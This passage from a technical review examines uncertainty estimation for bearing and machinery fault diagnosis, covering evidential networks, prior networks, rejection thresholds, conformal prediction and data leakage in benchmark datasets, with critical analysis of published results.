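A prior network also outputs a Dirichlet distribution, but it trains on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Hasan and colleagues credit the idea to Malinin and Gales. Lian and colleagues use a version of it in UBMF, their Bayesian method for imbalanced fault data, and give every training window a target distribution. If the chosen amount of evidence is 40, the target parameters are (1, 1, 41, 1) for an outer-race fault and (1, 1, 1, 1) for a window from outside the known classes. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the network's distribution from the target.

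When windows with the same signal have different targets, this loss is smallest at the average of the targets. A signal that comes equally often from a healthy bearing and an inner-race fault therefore gets the parameters (21, 21, 1, 1), as in the ambiguous example above. If a quarter of the training windows with a given signal are outside examples, and the loss weights all windows equally, the best total evidence is 30 instead of 40. The total therefore measures how likely a window is to belong to the known data rather than to the outside examples.

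A prior network is therefore a classifier combined with a trained detector of outside windows. It can miss an unknown fault that doesn't resemble any of the outside examples. Recordings from other machines can serve as these examples, but the network may learn to recognise the machines' sensors and mountings instead of their faults. Evidential deep learning needs no external data, which *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) counts as an advantage. The paper also shows that the evidential loss can be used to fine-tune an existing classifier, so a plant wouldn't have to train a new network.

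Prior networks are also closely related to the energy score. If the network uses α_k = exp(z_k), where z_k is the logit of class k, then p_k is the softmax probability and ln S is the negative energy. Training on outside examples, unlike ordinary training, trains the network to lower all its logits together on unfamiliar windows.

### Evidence under sensor noise

The most detailed bearing results come from Zhou, Chen and colleagues, in *Reliable and Intelligent Fault Diagnosis with Evidential VGG Neural Networks*. They arranged each window of 784 samples as a 28 × 28 image and trained an evidential version of VGG, a common image network, on clean windows from ten conditions in the Case Western data. They then added noise to the test windows of one condition at a time.

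The reported accuracy figures make the diagnoses look much better than they were. Each condition has its own accuracy figure, in which a window counts as correct if the network rightly assigns it to that condition or rightly excludes it. Nearly all of the 2,700 clean windows from the other nine conditions are correct by this measure, so the accuracy would be about 90% even if the network misdiagnosed all 300 noisy windows. For the medium ball fault under medium noise, the reported accuracy is 95.13%, but the network recognised only 51.33% of the noisy windows.

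The third column below gives an estimate of the same share for all ten conditions, assuming the network rarely assigned clean windows to the noisy condition.

| Noise | Reported accuracy | Affected windows diagnosed correctly | Average uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.90% | 99% | 4.3% |
| Slight (4 dB) | 98.09% | 81% | 34.9% |
| Medium (0 dB) | 95.29% | 53% | 52.5% |
| Strong (−4 dB) | 92.28% | 23% | 66.4% |

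The average uncertainty rises steeply as the diagnoses get worse, which is useful. On bearings from Xi'an Jiaotong University, it also rose from 2.0% without noise to 36.8% under strong noise, where 57% of the diagnoses were correct by the same estimate.

When Zhou, Chen and colleagues simulated a failing sensor with impulse noise, the network recognised 136 of the 300 windows with a medium ball fault. The published precision figures imply that it made the dangerous error of labelling at least 116 of the others healthy. The average uncertainty for this condition was 55.8%, but an average doesn't show how many of those mislabelled windows an uncertainty threshold would flag.

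These results also do not show that evidence works better than softmax confidence. Zhou, Chen and colleagues compared their network with other methods only on accuracy, so a softmax network might have become less confident to the same degree. Two of the windows they describe suggest that the evidence added very little. One had a confidence of 0.9486 and an uncertainty of 0.0552, and the other had 0.9416 and 0.0616. With ten classes, the highest uncertainties possible at these confidences are 0.0571 and 0.0649, so anyone who knew the confidence could have predicted the uncertainty to within 0.004.

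The test windows also overlapped heavily with the training windows, because neighbouring windows share 684 of their 784 samples and a random split put 70% of all windows into the training data. The clean results in particular would probably be worse on a separate recording.

This study added noise but no unseen faults. In *Trustworthy Fault Diagnosis with Uncertainty Estimation through Evidential Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Zhou, Chen and colleagues address unseen faults with a loss that also accounts for the risk of misclassification, and report that the network detects unknown classes effectively. *Trustworthy and intelligent fault diagnosis with effective denoising and evidential stacked GRU* (2024) removes noise from the signal before a recurrent network collects the evidence.

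In *A test-time adaptation method using evidential deep learning for online machinery fault diagnosis*, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2025) update the network while the machine is running. This is risky because the new windows have no labels. If the network confidently mistakes a new fault for a known one and then trains on that diagnosis, the error becomes harder to detect. Tian, Yu and colleagues correct the network's overconfident labels with a measure based on the spectrum, and use the evidence to adjust confidence and detect new faults. Another term keeps the evidence consistent so that the network doesn't forget what it learned earlier. They report better results than existing methods on three machinery datasets.

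### Whether evidence measures ignorance

The word "evidence" suggests a count. If it were one, an archive containing 40 windows with a certain vibration pattern, half from healthy bearings and half from inner-race faults, would give evidence of (20, 20, 0, 0) and an uncertainty of 0.09. Only four such windows, split the same way, would give (2, 2, 0, 0) and an uncertainty of 0.5. The uncertainty would then fall as the archive grew, as epistemic uncertainty should.

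The training losses, however, average over the training windows, so including every window ten times leaves the best output unchanged. Bengs and colleagues criticised evidential losses in 2022 for failing to give faithful epistemic uncertainty, and Shen and colleagues renewed the criticism in 2024. To show the problem, the table gives the uncertainty at which each loss is smallest when there are four classes, first for a signal that always comes from one class and then for a signal that comes equally often from two.

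| Training loss | One class | Two classes equally |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, no penalty | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error, penalty on wrong evidence, λ = 0.01 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Squared error, penalty on wrong evidence, λ = 0.1 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Squared error, penalty on wrong evidence, λ = 1 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Averaged cross-entropy, penalty on all evidence, λ = 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Prior network, target evidence 40 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

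None of these values depends on the number of recordings. The weight λ or the target evidence determines them, and the engineer chooses both.

In the original method, λ ends at 1. A completely familiar but ambiguous signal then has an uncertainty of 0.89, almost as high as that of a signal with no evidence. The penalty applies to each of the two classes whenever the other is the label, so the loss is lowest when the network gives little evidence to either. The loss therefore removes the distinction between ambiguity and ignorance that the Dirichlet output can express. The logarithmic loss that Zhou, Chen and colleagues used gives 0.84 in the same case, which agrees with their observation that windows with similar probabilities for several conditions tend to have high uncertainty.

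When a signal always comes from one class, the network has the opposite problem, because more evidence for that class always lowers the loss and the penalty doesn't apply to this evidence. Hasan and colleagues prove that no finite amount of evidence minimizes the loss, whatever the value of λ. In the earlier example, raising the evidence from 36 units to 396 lowers the loss from 0.011 to 0.0001 and the uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.01. If a plant has recorded only one ball fault, its network can therefore assign a very large amount of evidence to "ball fault".

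The fifth row applies the penalty to all the evidence, including that for the true class. The best evidence for class k is then q_k/λ, where q_k is the true probability of the class, so the total is 1/λ for every signal in the training data. This again distinguishes ambiguity from ignorance. But the total is the same for a fault with 30 training windows as for one with 3,000, so it still can't be used to tell which faults need more recordings.

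Training pushes the network towards these outputs on the kinds of signal it covers. Real networks don't fully reach them, and one that memorises its labels may be very certain about ambiguous windows too. For a new fault, the loss sets no target unless the training data included out-of-distribution examples, so the evidence depends on how the network extrapolates. It may well be low, because an unfamiliar window often activates few of the learned features. The same effect lowers softmax confidence, so a fair test has to compare evidence with softmax confidence on the same new faults.

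### Comparisons with softmax

Hasan and colleagues made this comparison for detecting errors. They trained the same 18-layer image network in four ways to sort blood-smear images into benign cells and three types of leukaemia, and tested each version on 3,242 images from another collection. They repeated the test with blur, noise, changed brightness and changed staining, each at three strengths. All the results are averages over five training runs.

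| Images | Highest AUROC for detecting errors | Lowest ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Softmax (0.998) | Softmax (0.003) |
| Blurred | Softmax (0.986) | Dropout (0.007) |
| Brightness changed | Softmax (0.945) | Dropout (0.061) |
| Staining changed | Dropout (0.770) | Evidential without penalty (0.112) |
| Noise added | Evidential with penalty (0.830) | Evidential without penalty (0.317) |

The evidential networks did best under noise, but even the lowest ECE there was 0.317, so none of the methods gave usable probabilities. On clean images, every method was more than 99.8% accurate, so the AUROC depends on only a few errors per run. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with five runs, the test could not have found any difference significant at the usual 5% level. The experiment gives no general reason to prefer evidential networks over softmax, but it doesn't show that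 the methods are equally good either.

Defenders of evidential networks can reasonably argue that the uncertainty only has to be useful, whatever its interpretation. It would then need testing on held-out faults, like any other uncertainty score. Evidential networks are also faster than dropout, taking about 0.94 milliseconds per image, the same as softmax, compared with 18.9 milliseconds for 20 dropout passes.

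Others have tried to fix the loss function. Hasan and colleagues cite Re-EDL, which casts doubt on several of the usual penalties, and Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki, who reduced the number of confident errors by gradually increasing the penalty. Hasan and colleagues themselves suggest penalizing the total evidence in a way that still lets the network separate the classes. However, if that penalty is the same for every class, it still gives the network no information about the number of recordings available.

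An engineer can check whether the evidence adds anything by plotting the uncertainty u against K(1 − c)/(K − 1) for windows from known classes and from held-out faults, where c is the confidence and K is the number of classes. If the points lie along the diagonal, the uncertainty adds no information beyond the confidence. If the evidence behaves like a count, retraining the network on a quarter of the recordings should raise the uncertainty.

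### Evidential learning with few examples of a fault

Class imbalance affects evidential networks much as it affects softmax networks. In *Uncertainty-aware Health Diagnostics via Class-balanced Evidential Deep Learning*, Xia, Dang and colleagues trained an evidential network on ten classes of small photographs. With balanced data, wrong classifications had higher uncertainty than right ones in every class. After they removed most of the examples of some classes, the network misclassified images from those classes with very low uncertainty.

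They give two reasons. The average loss weights each class by its share of the data, so confidently misclassifying a rare class adds little to the loss. The formula α_k = e_k + 1 also starts every class from the same value, although rare classes are harder to learn.

Their method averages the loss within each class and then across classes, so that every class counts equally. It also replaces the 1 in the formula with a trainable value β_k for each class and pulls these values towards the inverse of the class frequencies. In a plant where 97% of windows are healthy and each of three faults accounts for 1%, the inverse frequencies are 1.03 for healthy and 100 for each fault. With β_k at exactly these values, a window in which the network finds no evidence for any class would have a 0.3% probability of being healthy. This is a cautious default for an unknown vibration, but it will cause false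 alarms if the evidence for healthy windows is weak.

Xia, Dang and colleagues tested the method on lung sounds, skin lesions and heartbeats. The table gives the AUROC for detecting misclassifications and for detecting inputs from classes outside the training data, such as everyday photographs given to the skin classifier.

| Method | Errors: lungs | Errors: skin | Errors: heart | Unseen: lungs | Unseen: skin | Unseen: heart |
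|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 58.7% | 74.0% | 85.0% | 72.8% | 78.9% | 88.5% |
| Evidential | 60.3% | 74.7% | 84.3% | 73.4% | 80.3% | 88.7% |
| Softmax, oversampling | 60.5% | 80.1% | 59.7% | 74.2% | 92.7% | 75.8% |
| Evidential, oversampling | 62.0% | 83.0% | 84.8% | 76.8% | 89.6% | 92.0% |
| Ensemble, oversampling | 62.8% | 84.0% | 59.8% | 76.9% | 95.0% | 79.8% |
| Class-balanced evidential | 64.0% | 85.4% | 91.1% | 78.5% | 96.8% | 97.3% |

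The plain evidential network was never more than 1.6 percentage points better than softmax, and once it was slightly worse. Most of the gain comes from handling the class imbalance. The class-balanced method recognised 77.8% of heartbeats in an average class, but only 41.7% when Xia, Dang and colleagues restored the ordinary average loss. Replacing the trainable β_k with 1 caused a smaller drop, to 69.4%. The heartbeat results are somewhat uncertain because the rarest class makes up 0.5% of the data and the test set has 500 heartbeats, so two or three examples determine a fifth of the average recall.

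As with softmax, equal class weights shift the probabilities, so an operator has to correct them for the real fault rate. Even so, the ECE fell in all three tasks, for example from 0.214 to 0.095 for skin lesions. The plain networks may have been so overconfident that better classification lowered the ECE more than the shift raised it.

*Hybrid-EDL* combines an evidential network with oversampling and recalibration after training. It reports better classification, confidence estimates and OOD detection on synthetic and medical data with unequal class frequencies.

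The starting values can also make a network cautious about serious mistakes when it has little evidence, as *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification* proposes. For example, starting values of 1 for healthy and 5 for each of three faults give a window without evidence a 6% probability of being healthy. With 200 units of evidence for healthy, the probability rises to 93%, so the starting values hardly affect a clear case.

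### UBMF's diagnosis method

Lian and colleagues designed UBMF for plants that have only one to five labelled windows of each fault. It first learns features from unlabelled recordings of other machines by comparing altered versions of the same window. The alterations can be mild, such as adding a little noise, or strong, such as stretching parts of the signal in time. A classifier then describes each condition by a mean and a covariance matrix in feature space.

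One window is far too little for such a description, so UBMF combines it with a prior learned from other diagnosis tasks. The estimated mean for a condition with N windows is

(λη + N·x̄) / (λ + N)

where x̄ is the average of the windows, η the prior mean and λ the weight of the prior. With λ at its starting value of 1, a single window moves the estimate halfway from the prior mean to the window, and five windows move it five sixths of the way. UBMF does the same for the covariance and then averages over the values that remain plausible.

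Unlike the evidential losses, this accounts for the scarcity of data, because N appears in the formula. But the result still divides all the probability among the known conditions. When a window is far from all of them, the published formula assigns nearly all the probability to the condition with the fewest examples, because that condition has the widest tails. An unknown fault could therefore get a confident diagnosis here too. UBMF needs a separate network, the sample selector, to reject such windows.

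The headline result is an average improvement of 42.22% over the best competing method in diagnosis from a few examples, across ten datasets. It does not measure the quality of the uncertainty. The improvement is relative, so it becomes very large when the competitor does badly. It was 193.42% on the Paderborn data and 1.23% on the Jiangnan data. Without the Paderborn data, the average is 25.4%.

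### UBMF's test on unknown faults

The sample selector is a prior network, and Lian and colleagues used windows from other datasets as its outside examples. In one test, the known conditions were healthy, inner-race fault and outer-race fault. The unknown ones were a rolling-element fault and four combinations of faults. Lian and colleagues ranked five ways of detecting unknown faults by AUROC on each dataset and then averaged the ranks:

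| Detection method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Selector, differential entropy and maximum probability | 1.22 |
| Separate network that only detects anomalies | 2.22 |
| Selector, maximum probability | 3.56 |
| Selector, mutual information | 3.72 |
| Diagnosis network, maximum probability | 4.28 |

Differential entropy measures how spread out the Dirichlet distribution is. For the earlier four-class examples, it is −1.8 with no evidence, −6.8 for the evidence (20, 20, 0, 0) and −8.4 for (40, 0, 0, 0), so it clearly separates an unfamiliar window from an ambiguous one.

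These rankings support the view that maximum probability is a weak indicator of unknown faults, but the support is limited. The best method includes maximum probability, and Lian and colleagues did not rank differential entropy alone. The second-best method has no Dirichlet output, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from training on outside examples. Ranks also don't show the size of the differences, so a method could rank first in every comparison by only a tenth of a percentage point. Mutual information, which the paper's theoretical section recommends for measuring the model's uncertainty, did slightly worse than maximum probability.

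Detection and diagnosis conflicted when one network did both. The selector's anomaly detection improved early in training and then declined, and it distinguished poorly between the known conditions. A plant might do better with a separate network for each task.

Lian and colleagues criticise softmax for not separating kinds of uncertainty, but in their theoretical section they use the same formula, the entropy of the class probabilities, to measure both noise and unfamiliarity. UBMF first removes windows whose uncertainty exceeds a limit (the paper allows "any uncertainty metric" here), and then rejects those whose largest class probability is below a threshold.

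Lian and colleagues tested this rule on five tasks where fewer than 70% of the diagnoses were correct without it. At thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the accuracy of the accepted diagnoses reached the threshold in 13 of 15 cases. For example, it was 74.2%, 83.3% and 93.6% on the Jiangnan data. On the IMS bearing data, it was 87.7% at a threshold of 0.9, whereas a well-calibrated classifier would reach at least 90%, since every accepted diagnosis has a confidence of at least 0.9. They don't report in their results table how many windows the rule rejected, so it may have rejected many to achieve these accuracies.

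Confidence remained unreliable when examples were scarce. In 100 tasks with one to five labelled windows per fault, the calibration error was fairly high, and Lian and colleagues conclude that with so few, it is hard to predict how well a model will work later.

They add a calibration loss to the selector's training, but the paper defines it in two incompatible ways. The first definition is

(|b|/K²) Σ_c (1 − conf(N_c))^v + (1/M) Σ_m (acc(b_m) − conf(b_m))

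where conf and acc are average confidence and accuracy, v is an exponent and M is the number of confidence bins. Both sums fall as confidence rises. If accuracy is 0.80, raising the confidence from 0.80 to 0.95 changes the right sum's contribution from 0 to −0.15, so minimising this loss rewards overconfidence. Taking the absolute value of each difference would correct the right sum.

The second definition is −ln(1 − p_max), where p_max is the largest class probability. It rises from 0.69 at a confidence of 0.5 to 4.6 at 0.99, so minimising it lowers confidence. The formula penalises every confident prediction, including correct ones, although Lian and colleagues describe it as a penalty on confident predictions for uncertain samples.

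In the paper's experiment, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank with the calibration loss and grew without it, so the program probably used something closer to the second definition. Anyone who reimplements UBMF has to choose between the two definitions. A reliability diagram from validation windows will show whether the choice reduced the overconfidence or made it worse.

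## Setting a rejection threshold and testing it fairly

Softmax confidence, feature distance, mutual information and evidential uncertainty are only numbers until an engineer sets a rejection threshold, beyond which a diagnosis goes to a person. The procedure is the same for every score:

1. Give the score a direction, so that a higher value means more doubt. For softmax, add up the probabilities of all classes except the top one.
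2. Run windows from known conditions, which the network did not train on, through the finished network and save their scores.
3. Choose the threshold from these scores and freeze it.
4. On a separate test set, count how many known windows and how many windows of a held-out fault exceed it.
5. In service, accept diagnoses below the threshold and refer the others.

### Two rules for choosing the threshold

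Jalayer and colleagues compared two rules for step 3 in their study of bearing ensembles. The interquartile rule, familiar from box plots, uses only known windows:

τ = Q3 + 1.5 · (Q3 − Q1)

A quarter of the entropies lie below Q1, and three quarters lie below Q3. If Q1 is 0.0004 and Q3 is 0.0064, the threshold is 0.0154.

For normally distributed scores, this rule rejects about 0.35% of known windows. Entropies are usually far from normal, because most are tiny and a few are thousands of times larger. If their logarithms are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the rule rejects 13%. Jalayer and colleagues' four models rejected between 9.0% and 14.9% of known windows on average. Applying the same rule to the logarithm of the entropy would reduce the 13% to 0.35%, even though taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the windows. Choosing the false-alarm rate directly is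 simpler. A threshold at the 98th percentile of the validation scores rejects about 2% of known windows, whatever the scale.

The F1 rule tries every entropy in the validation set as a threshold and keeps the one with the highest

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the unknown windows it rejects, FP the known windows it rejects and FN the unknown windows it accepts. This usually gives a higher threshold. For the Bayesian network with inner-race faults held out, the interquartile rule gave 0.0902 and the F1 rule 0.5081. The higher threshold cut the share of known windows rejected from 16.9% to 2.6%, but detection of the unseen fault fell from 98.0% to 77.0%.

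Jalayer and colleagues call the F1 rule the more pragmatic choice because it requires fewer manual checks. But the rule needs validation recordings of the unknown fault, and a plant that had those recordings would use them for training. A fairer test would choose the threshold using one held-out fault and evaluate it on another.

The F1 rule can also fail when the score barely separates the two groups. In the noise experiments, 20% of the windows were noisy, so the best F1 with a useless score is 0.33, which comes from rejecting every window. This may explain why, for slight impulse noise, the F1 rule set the Bayesian network's threshold at 0.0035, far below the interquartile rule's 0.2965.

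### How rarity changes the meaning of an alarm

In the held-out tests, about one window in six came from the unknown condition. Unknown faults are much rarer in a plant. The mixed ensemble caught 97.5% of unknown windows with 10.3% false alarms under the interquartile rule, and 89.1% with 1.8% under the F1 rule. For 10,000 windows, these rates give:

| Unknown windows | Rule | Unknown windows caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
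|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | Interquartile | 1,625 | 858 | 65% |
| 1,667 | F1 | 1,485 | 150 | 91% |
| 100 | Interquartile | 98 | 1,020 | 9% |
| 100 | F1 | 89 | 178 | 33% |
| 10 | Interquartile | 10 | 1,029 | 0.9% |
| 10 | F1 | 9 | 180 | 5% |

If 1% of windows contain unknown faults, nine out of ten of the detector's alarms are false, even though it catches 97.5% of those faults. The network and threshold are the same as in the laboratory, but the proportion of windows with unknown faults has changed.

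At 43 milliseconds each, 10,000 windows last about seven minutes, and nobody could check 1,020 false alarms in that time. A continuous monitor has to combine windows before raising an alarm. For example, it could require at least five of ten windows to exceed the threshold. If the windows were independent, this would cut a false-alarm rate of 10.3% per window to 0.2% per group of ten. But windows from one machine are not independent, and a healthy bearing with an unusual housing might exceed the threshold in all ten. The engineer should therefore measure false alarms per machine per day on long healthy recordings.

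### Costs and separate thresholds for each fault

With 1% unknown faults, lowering the threshold from the F1 value to the interquartile value catches 8.4 more unknown windows but adds about 840 false alarms, or about 100 for each extra window caught. The lower threshold is therefore worthwhile only if missing an unknown fault window is worse than making 100 needless inspections.

Chen and Zeng, in *Trustworthy Abnormality Detection from Welding Images Through Class-Conditional Conformal Learning*, work with costs of about this ratio. In their data, from a public challenge, accepting a defective weld costs 3,000 and rejecting a good one costs 30. Referral to a person costs 20 for a good weld and 41 for a defective one, while correct automatic decisions cost 0.4 and 26.4. If p is the probability of a defect, the expected costs are:

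- accept: 0.4 + 2,999.6p
- refer: 20 + 21p
- reject: 30 − 3.6p

Accepting a weld is cheapest when p, its probability of having a defect, is below 0.66%. Referral is cheapest between 0.66% and 41%, and rejection above 41%. A classifier that chooses the more probable label would accept a weld with a 40% chance of a defect. If referral becomes ten times as expensive, it is never the cheapest option, and the system should reject every weld with p above 0.99%.

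These limits require accurate probabilities near 1%, which few classifiers produce. The expected-cost rule reduced the average cost per image from 33.85 to 9.44 for a network trained without class weights, but raised it from 7.49 to 9.15 for one trained with them, probably because the weights had distorted the probabilities. Temperature scaling raised the rule's cost on average. Chen and Zeng suggest that the good welds, which were 45 times as common as the defective ones, largely determined the temperature.

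Different faults can also need different thresholds. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) replaces the softmax output with a separate yes-or-no output for each fault. The model can then report two faults in the same bearing, and the engineer can set each threshold by the cost of missing that fault. On bearings from the University of Ottawa, thresholds that caught 90% of each fault type gave false-alarm rates of 6.5% for inner-race faults, 7.6% for outer-race faults, 9.1% for ball faults and 46.3% for cage faults, so a single threshold would not suit all four. If no output exceeds its threshold, the model has detected no known fault in that window, but the bearing may still have an unknown one.

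### Conformal prediction

A rejected diagnosis tells the inspector nothing about where to look. Conformal prediction instead outputs a set of possible conditions that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). The usual version for classifiers works with any trained network:

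1. Collect n labelled windows that the network did not train on.
2. For each, calculate s = 1 − p, where p is the softmax probability of the true class.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the bottom as the limit q. Here α is the permitted error rate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. For a new window, output every class whose 1 − p is at most q.

With 19 calibration windows and α = 0.1, the position is ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18. If the 18th score is 0.90, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.10. In the earlier four-class example, the probabilities were 0.041 for healthy, 0.111 for an inner-race fault, 0.823 for an outer-race fault and 0.025 for a ball fault, so the output is "inner-race or outer-race fault".

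The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If the new window comes from the same source as the 19 others, the score of its true class is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. The set contains the true class if that score is among the lowest 18, which has a probability of 18/20. The guarantee holds even if the network's probabilities are badly calibrated, although poor probabilities make the sets larger.

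The same argument gives a rejection threshold for entropy or feature distance. If the threshold is the score in that position among known windows, at most a share α of new known windows will exceed it on average. This guarantee limits false alarms, but not how many unknown faults the score will miss. An unseen ball fault with a confidence of 0.997 still gets a set containing only one class, which is wrong.

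### Rare faults and class-conditional sets

The 90% is an average over all windows. In a plant where 97% of windows are healthy, the sets can still reach 90% if they contain the true condition for 92.8% of healthy windows and for no faulty ones. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) warns of the same problem in hard cases generally.

Class-conditional conformal prediction calculates a separate limit q for each class from that class's calibration windows, so each class has its own 90% guarantee. Suppose the limit is 0.20 for healthy and 0.97 for ball faults, which are harder for the network to classify. A window with probabilities of 0.93 for healthy and 0.05 for a ball fault then gets the set "healthy or ball fault", whereas the single limit of 0.90 would have given "healthy" alone.

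Rare faults may have too few calibration windows. If a fault has fewer than nine at α = 0.1, the position in step 3 exceeds n, and the only safe choice is to include that fault in every set. The minimum rises to 19 windows for 95% coverage and 99 for 99%.

Chen and Zeng tested ordinary and class-conditional sets on welds, with only 49 defective images for calibration. When referral cost ten times the normal amount and training used no class weights, ordinary sets identified 6.87% of defective welds and class-conditional sets identified 86.89%. The benefit was mainly fewer referrals, which lowered the average cost per image from 23.4 to 15.6. The published costs imply that ordinary sets referred about 80 of the 100 defective welds to a person and missed about 13, while class-conditional sets missed at most about 10. At the normal referral cost, the average cost was almost the same for both.

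Acting only on selected sets also weakens the coverage guarantee, a problem that *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) addresses. Suppose an engineer looks only at sets that omit "healthy", and class-conditional sets omit it for 10% of healthy windows. Among 10,000 windows with 100 faults, the healthy windows produce 990 wrong sets for the engineer to look at, and the faulty windows produce at most 100 right ones. At most about 9% of the sets the engineer looks at therefore contain the true condition.

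### When the machine or the operating condition changes

The rank argument holds only if the calibration windows and the new window are exchangeable, meaning that they could swap places without changing the statistics. A window recorded at a new speed violates this condition. If the true class's probability now often falls below 0.10, the set will often omit that class, and the output will not show that the guarantee no longer holds.

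Mei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests*, appear to show the opposite. They trained five image networks on bearing data from Case Western Reserve University and tested them on data from Southeast University in China, then did the reverse. Accuracy was only 24 to 36% with four classes, yet the prediction sets contained the true condition at least as often as intended, because the calibration used labelled windows from the test machine. A plant seldom has labelled windows from a new machine, and if it did, it could use them to retrain the network.

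The sets were also nearly useless, because at 90% coverage they contained an average of 3.0 to 3.8 of the four classes. A program that ignored the vibration and listed all four classes for 90% of windows and none for the rest would have the same coverage guarantee, with an average of 3.6 classes per set.

Mei and colleagues also claim that their method limits false alarms to α, but their decision rule doesn't. It reports a fault whenever the set contains any fault class, so a healthy window with the set "healthy or ball fault" causes a false alarm even though the set contains the right answer. To limit false alarms to α, the system should raise an alarm only if the set omits "healthy", and q should be calculated from healthy windows alone.

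Bùi, in *Blockwise Joint Conformal Prediction for Simultaneous Multi-Component Condition Monitoring of Hydraulic Systems*, shows that it matters whether the 95% applies to each component, to all components in a cycle, or to all components over a run of cycles. The data came from a test rig with four components, each in one of several states, and ten operating cycles for each combination of states. With separate 95% prediction sets for the components, all four sets were correct in 82% of cycles, close to 0.95⁴ = 81%. All four were correct throughout all ten cycles for 50 to 55% of the combinations.

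Bùi then used the largest score over all components and cycles as the score of the whole combination, and calibrated on whole combinations. Random forests now covered 94.6% of combinations and logistic regression 97.1%. The sets left an average of 14 of the 144 possible system states with random forests but 104 with logistic regression, so the same guarantee can be fairly useful or almost useless. On cycles recorded before the rig had stabilised, the random forests' coverage fell to 83%.

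The same approach suits bearings. A thousand calibration windows from one bearing are not independent examples, and they provide little information about the next bearing. For the guarantee to hold for a new bearing, each calibration bearing should count once, so a 95% guarantee needs at least 19 bearings.

### Overlapping windows in the Case Western data

Data leakage means that a test contains information from training that the network would not have in service. This can easily happen by accident with the Case Western bearing data. Jalayer and colleagues started a new 512-sample window every 200 samples, so neighbouring windows share 312 samples and windows two places apart share 112. They randomly assigned 70% of the windows to training. A typical test window overlaps four others, and the chance that none of the four is in the training data is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. About 99% of the known test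 windows therefore contain vibration that the network saw in training.

Larger steps between windows would stop the training and test sets from sharing samples, but both sets would still include the same bearings. Each combination of fault type, size and location in this dataset comes from a single damaged bearing, so a random split tests whether the network recognises bearings that were in its training data.

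The problem is worse for uncertainty scores because the leak affects only one group. The known test windows come from bearings used in training, while the held-out fault comes from bearings absent from training. A score that detected only unfamiliar bearings would look like an excellent detector of unfamiliar faults. Its threshold would also be too low in use, where even known faults occur on new bearings. The test lacks a control group of known faults on new bearings.

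There is no clean way to split healthy windows between training and test sets. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) points out that the dataset has a single healthy configuration, so any division of the healthy data leaks. Vieira and colleagues work around this by using the undamaged bearing at the other end of the motor, which gives them one healthy bearing for training and one for testing.

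The files have other problems. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues discovered that their own "ball" and "inner-race" classes were both inner-race faults, recorded at 12,000 and 48,000 samples per second. They also found that the healthy files use the higher rate, so a network can tell healthy from faulty by the time scale alone unless someone resamples them.

### How much leakage inflates the results

Vieira and colleagues examined 18 bearing diagnosis papers from 2025. Eight split the windows at random, nine split them by operating condition, and one did not explain its split. None reported a result below 94%. Vieira and colleagues also cite two earlier surveys, which found that 40 of 41 Case Western studies were open to this bias and that only six of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024 split their data rigorously.

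To measure the effect, they trained a convolutional network once per split and changed only the test windows. A lower score on new bearings therefore can't result from having less training data. The table gives the AUROC for detecting each fault type, averaged over the types, with raw vibration as input:

| Source of the test windows | Ottawa | Paderborn | Case Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bearings | 87.3% | 54.3% | 63.2% |
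| Training bearings, other condition or damage level | 90.2% | 86.9% | 100% |
| Training bearings, repeated recording | – | 98.6% | – |
| Unused part of the training recordings | 99.9% | 98.6% | 100% |

On the Paderborn data, the same network classifies bearings it was trained on almost perfectly but does little better than guessing on new ones. Testing at a new load or speed, which many researchers consider strict, removes only part of this leak on the Paderborn data and none of it on the Case Western data. The leak raises accuracy less on the Ottawa data, partly because only the severe-fault test windows came from training bearings.

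The 63.2% is unusually low because the Case Western networks had only three training recordings. With 12 faulty bearings for training, the best convolutional network reached 74.5% on new bearings, and a random forest using hand-made features reached 85.1%.

Leakage can also lead an engineer to choose the wrong method. On new Paderborn bearings, using the envelope spectrum as input gave 77.0%, against 54.3% for raw vibration, but in the most leaky test the two differed by only 1.4 points. In a simulation where no classifier could exceed 90.3% on new bearings, logistic regression exceeded that limit in the leaky test and outscored a small decision tree. On new bearings, the tree did better once there were at least four training bearings.

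These experiments measured diagnosis, not confidence. But a network that has memorised its training bearings probably gives low-entropy outputs for all of them, so tests that reuse those bearings are likely to make known windows look more certain than they would be in service.

### Uncertainty scores under stricter splits

Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues compared confidence scores on Jiangnan bearings at a speed absent from training. They first corrected a random split that had given 82.6% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 40.6% when they held out 1,000 rpm, the easiest case, and to 27.1% and 24.7% when they held out 800 and 600 rpm. At 1,000 rpm, the ensemble recognised 85% of outer-race windows but only 21% of healthy ones, so a change of speed would have set off alarms on a healthy machine most of the time.

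They then accepted windows in order of certainty. The last column of the table averages the error rate over all possible shares of accepted windows, so lower is better.

| Score | Accuracy, all windows | Accuracy, most certain half | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, own confidence | 57.9% | 57.5% | 0.377 |
| Ensemble, predictive entropy | 40.6% | 55.8% | 0.392 |
| Ensemble, maximum probability | 40.6% | 53.4% | 0.405 |
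| Ensemble, disagreement between votes | 40.6% | 52.1% | 0.445 |

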